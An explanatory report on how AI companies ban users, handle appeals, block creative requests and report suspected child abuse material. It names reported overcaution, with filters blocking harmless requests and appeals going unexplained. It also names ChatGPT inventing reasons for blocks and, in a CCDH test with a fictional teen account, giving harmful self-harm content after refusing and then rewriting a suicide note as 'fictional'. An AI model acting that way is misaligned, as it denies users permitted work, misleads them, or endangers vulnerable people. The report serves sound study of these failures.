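Microsoft can suspend people from Bing's image and video creation tools temporarily or permanently. In the first half of 2026, it received 1,817 appeals over image and video creation in Bing and two over images that users had uploaded. It doesn't report how many people it suspended or how many appeals succeeded, so outsiders can't calculate an appeal rate or an overturn rate.

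OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports complaints from EU users in the separate spreadsheets mentioned in the previous section. According to its report for 2024, a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations.

Some of OpenAI's known errors might never appear in appeals data. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates from June 5, 2026, when a fault led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. OpenAI started investigating at 13:26 UTC and was restoring access about two hours later. If a company restores accounts in bulk without waiting for appeals, its overturn rate will leave out those mistakes, even though the company is surest of them.

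A user on OpenAI's forum, rvarella, wrote in *Account Deactivated* that they received a ban email on the same day as the fault. They appealed and got what they described as an automated rejection. OpenAI's support staff first mentioned the known fault, then said the appropriate team had reviewed the account and the decision stood, and refused to give any more information. rvarella asked how to disprove an accusation without knowing what it was. The user may have broken a rule, or OpenAI may have overlooked one of its own errors, but neither rvarella nor an outsider can tell which.

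### What a banned user learns

Some ban notices don't name a rule. In *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), a user quotes an email from OpenAI about "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies". The user had just tried to verify their identity, and the page had crashed. They guessed that a system error had caused the ban but couldn't confirm this from the email.

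The user had trouble contesting the decision too. OpenAI's support chat replied that it couldn't find the account, whatever the user typed.

Other notices are more specific. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). From the label, the researcher at least knew which activity to defend. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days, apologized and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

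A reason is less useful if the user can't see the evidence. In November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained of sudden bans. According to 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), one Pro subscriber learned that OpenAI had linked the account to another it had closed earlier. The user denied ever having another account and appealed. OpenAI upheld the ban about an hour later. Either software or a human reviewer could have decided the appeal in that time. Without knowing what the link was, the user couldn't show that it was wrong.

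Another Pro user in the same report received no email, only the error code "account_deactivated". In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI says it "may notify" users with details and reasons, but it does not promise to.

An account can be banned without a moderation classifier being involved. OpenAI also deactivates accounts when users share passwords or fail to verify their identity, or when a hacker appears to have taken over. In the last case, the ban is meant to protect the user.

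Anthropic's notices vary in a similar way. In April 2026, it suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reports that Anthropic cited policy violations without naming the terms involved. It later restored access, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive. Belo's chief technology officer complained that the only way to appeal was through a Google form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*.

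The Belo case also shows a problem with counting reversals. If one successful appeal restores 60 accounts, a company could record one reversal or 60, and Anthropic doesn't explain which it does.

*None-US Claude users* (Amir6, 2026) describes a June email that did name a rule. Anthropic wrote that "suspicious signals" indicated a possible breach of its policy on supported countries, and it refunded the user's subscription and credits. It didn't identify the signals, so a user who sent proof of where they live still couldn't find out whether a VPN, a payment card or something else had caused the ban.

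Anthropic now has users log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Consumers banned under the usage policy can also download their data there, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. If Anthropic has paused an entire organization, its members see a notice and can request a review. These changes would help a company like Belo find the right form, but they don't guarantee a more specific reason for a ban.

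### Complaints about blocked creative work

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the rules of generative AI products and users' experience of them in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. They read the policies of 14 American products in late 2024. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the legal system, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or removed images. DreamStudio, an image generator, only suggested trying another prompt.

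The researchers then analyzed 130 Reddit threads, with 3,839 comments, about creative work with six products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They counted how many of the products drew each kind of complaint.

| Complaint | Products | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks on harmless requests | 5 of 6 | A portrait request that used the word "headshot" |
| Different results for similar requests | 5 of 6 | A filter stopped a wedding of Batman and Catwoman but allowed one of Nightwing and Starfire |
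| No allowance for context | 6 of 6 | Limits on violence in fiction |
| Unclear explanations | 5 of 6 | "I can't assist with that request" |
| Vague policies | 3 of 6 | No public list of blocked words |
| Slow or useless appeals | 3 of 6 | Five months to recover an account |

Some users asked the chatbot why their content had been blocked. One had requested pencil sketches of foxes, and the filter blocked one of the four images. ChatGPT said it didn't know why. Others got explanations that made no sense. If a separate classifier blocks an image, the chatbot may have no record of the reason, and any reason it then gives is made up. A user who relies on that explanation in an appeal may be defending something that didn't trigger the block.

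The study also describes one person who made images with ChatGPT and received so many warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and eventually stopped using the tool. Counts of blocks and appeals would miss this effect. Another user complained that each warning seemed to count towards a ban, although nobody had told users which words to avoid.

These results show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are, because Gao and colleagues searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "flag", and people whose requests go through have little reason to post. They also had to rely on users' own accounts of whether a request was harmless. Still, users of three products praised the filters for stopping harmful images, and posts about all six products included examples of filters blocking pornography, scams or hate speech.

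The harmless requests that users reported included images of children, which a filter could mistake for child abuse. In most categories, a mistake would mean the user loses a picture, but when the company suspects abuse material, it may also report the user.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

AI companies send reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting system. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026:

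| How Anthropic found the material | Reports |
|---|---|
| Matches with known images | 12,614 |
| A classifier for new material | 2,018 |
| Other reports, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |

These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the missing 254.

A company finds known images by comparing the hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded picture with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. Microsoft's Bing uses MD5, which finds only exact copies, and PhotoDNA, which can also recognize slightly altered ones. Microsoft's analysts check the images behind the hashes that outside organizations supply. A match is strong evidence because an error usually requires a wrong database entry or two different pictures that produce a match.

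Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported before. Finding one requires a classifier that assesses what the picture shows, including whether the person is a child and whether the content is sexual. The classifier could misclassify a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath, a picture of a rash meant for a doctor, or an adult who looks young.

As with other rare harms, most flags may be wrong even if the classifier is very accurate. If the company reported all of them, innocent people could face a police investigation for one of the most serious crimes, and getting their accounts back wouldn't undo that. False reports also take up investigators' time. But a miss can be even worse, because a new image may show an unidentified child who is still being abused. Raising the threshold to protect innocent users would leave more of these children undiscovered.

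Human review reduces this conflict. OpenAI compares uploads to its consumer products with known images and also runs classifiers from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. When a classifier flags content, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. OpenAI reports it to NCMEC only if the moderator decides it is illegal. The classifier can therefore have a low threshold without every false positive leading to a report.

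The company could easily calculate the classifier's precision by counting how many flags its moderators reject, but it doesn't publish that figure. Anthropic doesn't publish one either, and doesn't say on its transparency page whether it has a person check each flag before sending a report.

Report totals can't fill the gap. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. It had sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads, so the totals cover more than the abuse images people have. They also depend on how many people use its products and how hard it looks for such uploads and requests.

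Anthropic's totals have grown quickly as well. Anthropic (2025) reported 421 pieces of content for the second half of 2024. The total rose to 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. Anthropic first mentioned classifiers alongside hash matching with the 5,005 figure, so better detection may explain part of that increase. The latest figure, 15,079, counts reports instead of pieces of content, and the two can differ a lot. For example, OpenAI's 947 reports in early 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content.

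### Reports of harm that the filters missed

Banned users can complain about false positives, but someone else usually has to report a false negative. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested how OpenAI handles such reports.

In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers set up an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders, and sometimes added that the request was for a presentation. The answers included a five-day plan for eating about 500 calories a day and factors that a young person might weigh in choosing when and where to die.

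In another answer, ChatGPT declined to write a realistic suicide note, then wrote a goodbye letter that it called fictional. A researcher who counted refusals by searching for stock phrases could record this answer as a refusal.

The next day, the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one through OpenAI's form for EU users. They checked the girl's inbox for two weeks and found one reply, which arrived after seven days. It didn't identify the report it was answering, address the harmful content or explain what the user could do next.

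The test measured replies, so it doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the other 19 reports. The company may have treated all 20 as one case because they came from the same account. OpenAI says it closes reports without further action if it finds no violation, and promises to tell people about enforcement only "as appropriate". A worried parent therefore couldn't tell a rejected report from one that nobody had read.

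The sample was also small. Even if OpenAI had handled each report separately, 1 reply in 20 would be consistent with a true reply rate of up to about 25%. The researchers chose the worst answers from two conversations designed to produce them, so the test doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives such answers to real teenagers. OpenAI has since replaced the model.

Brandstätter (2025) covered the findings in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* at the end of October, while the European Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the test of its reporting form. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU initiative, a speaker taking questions after a presentation of CCDH's wider findings on chatbots said OpenAI had replied that it was constantly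 working to improve its safety features. That reply doesn't address whether anyone read the 20 reports.
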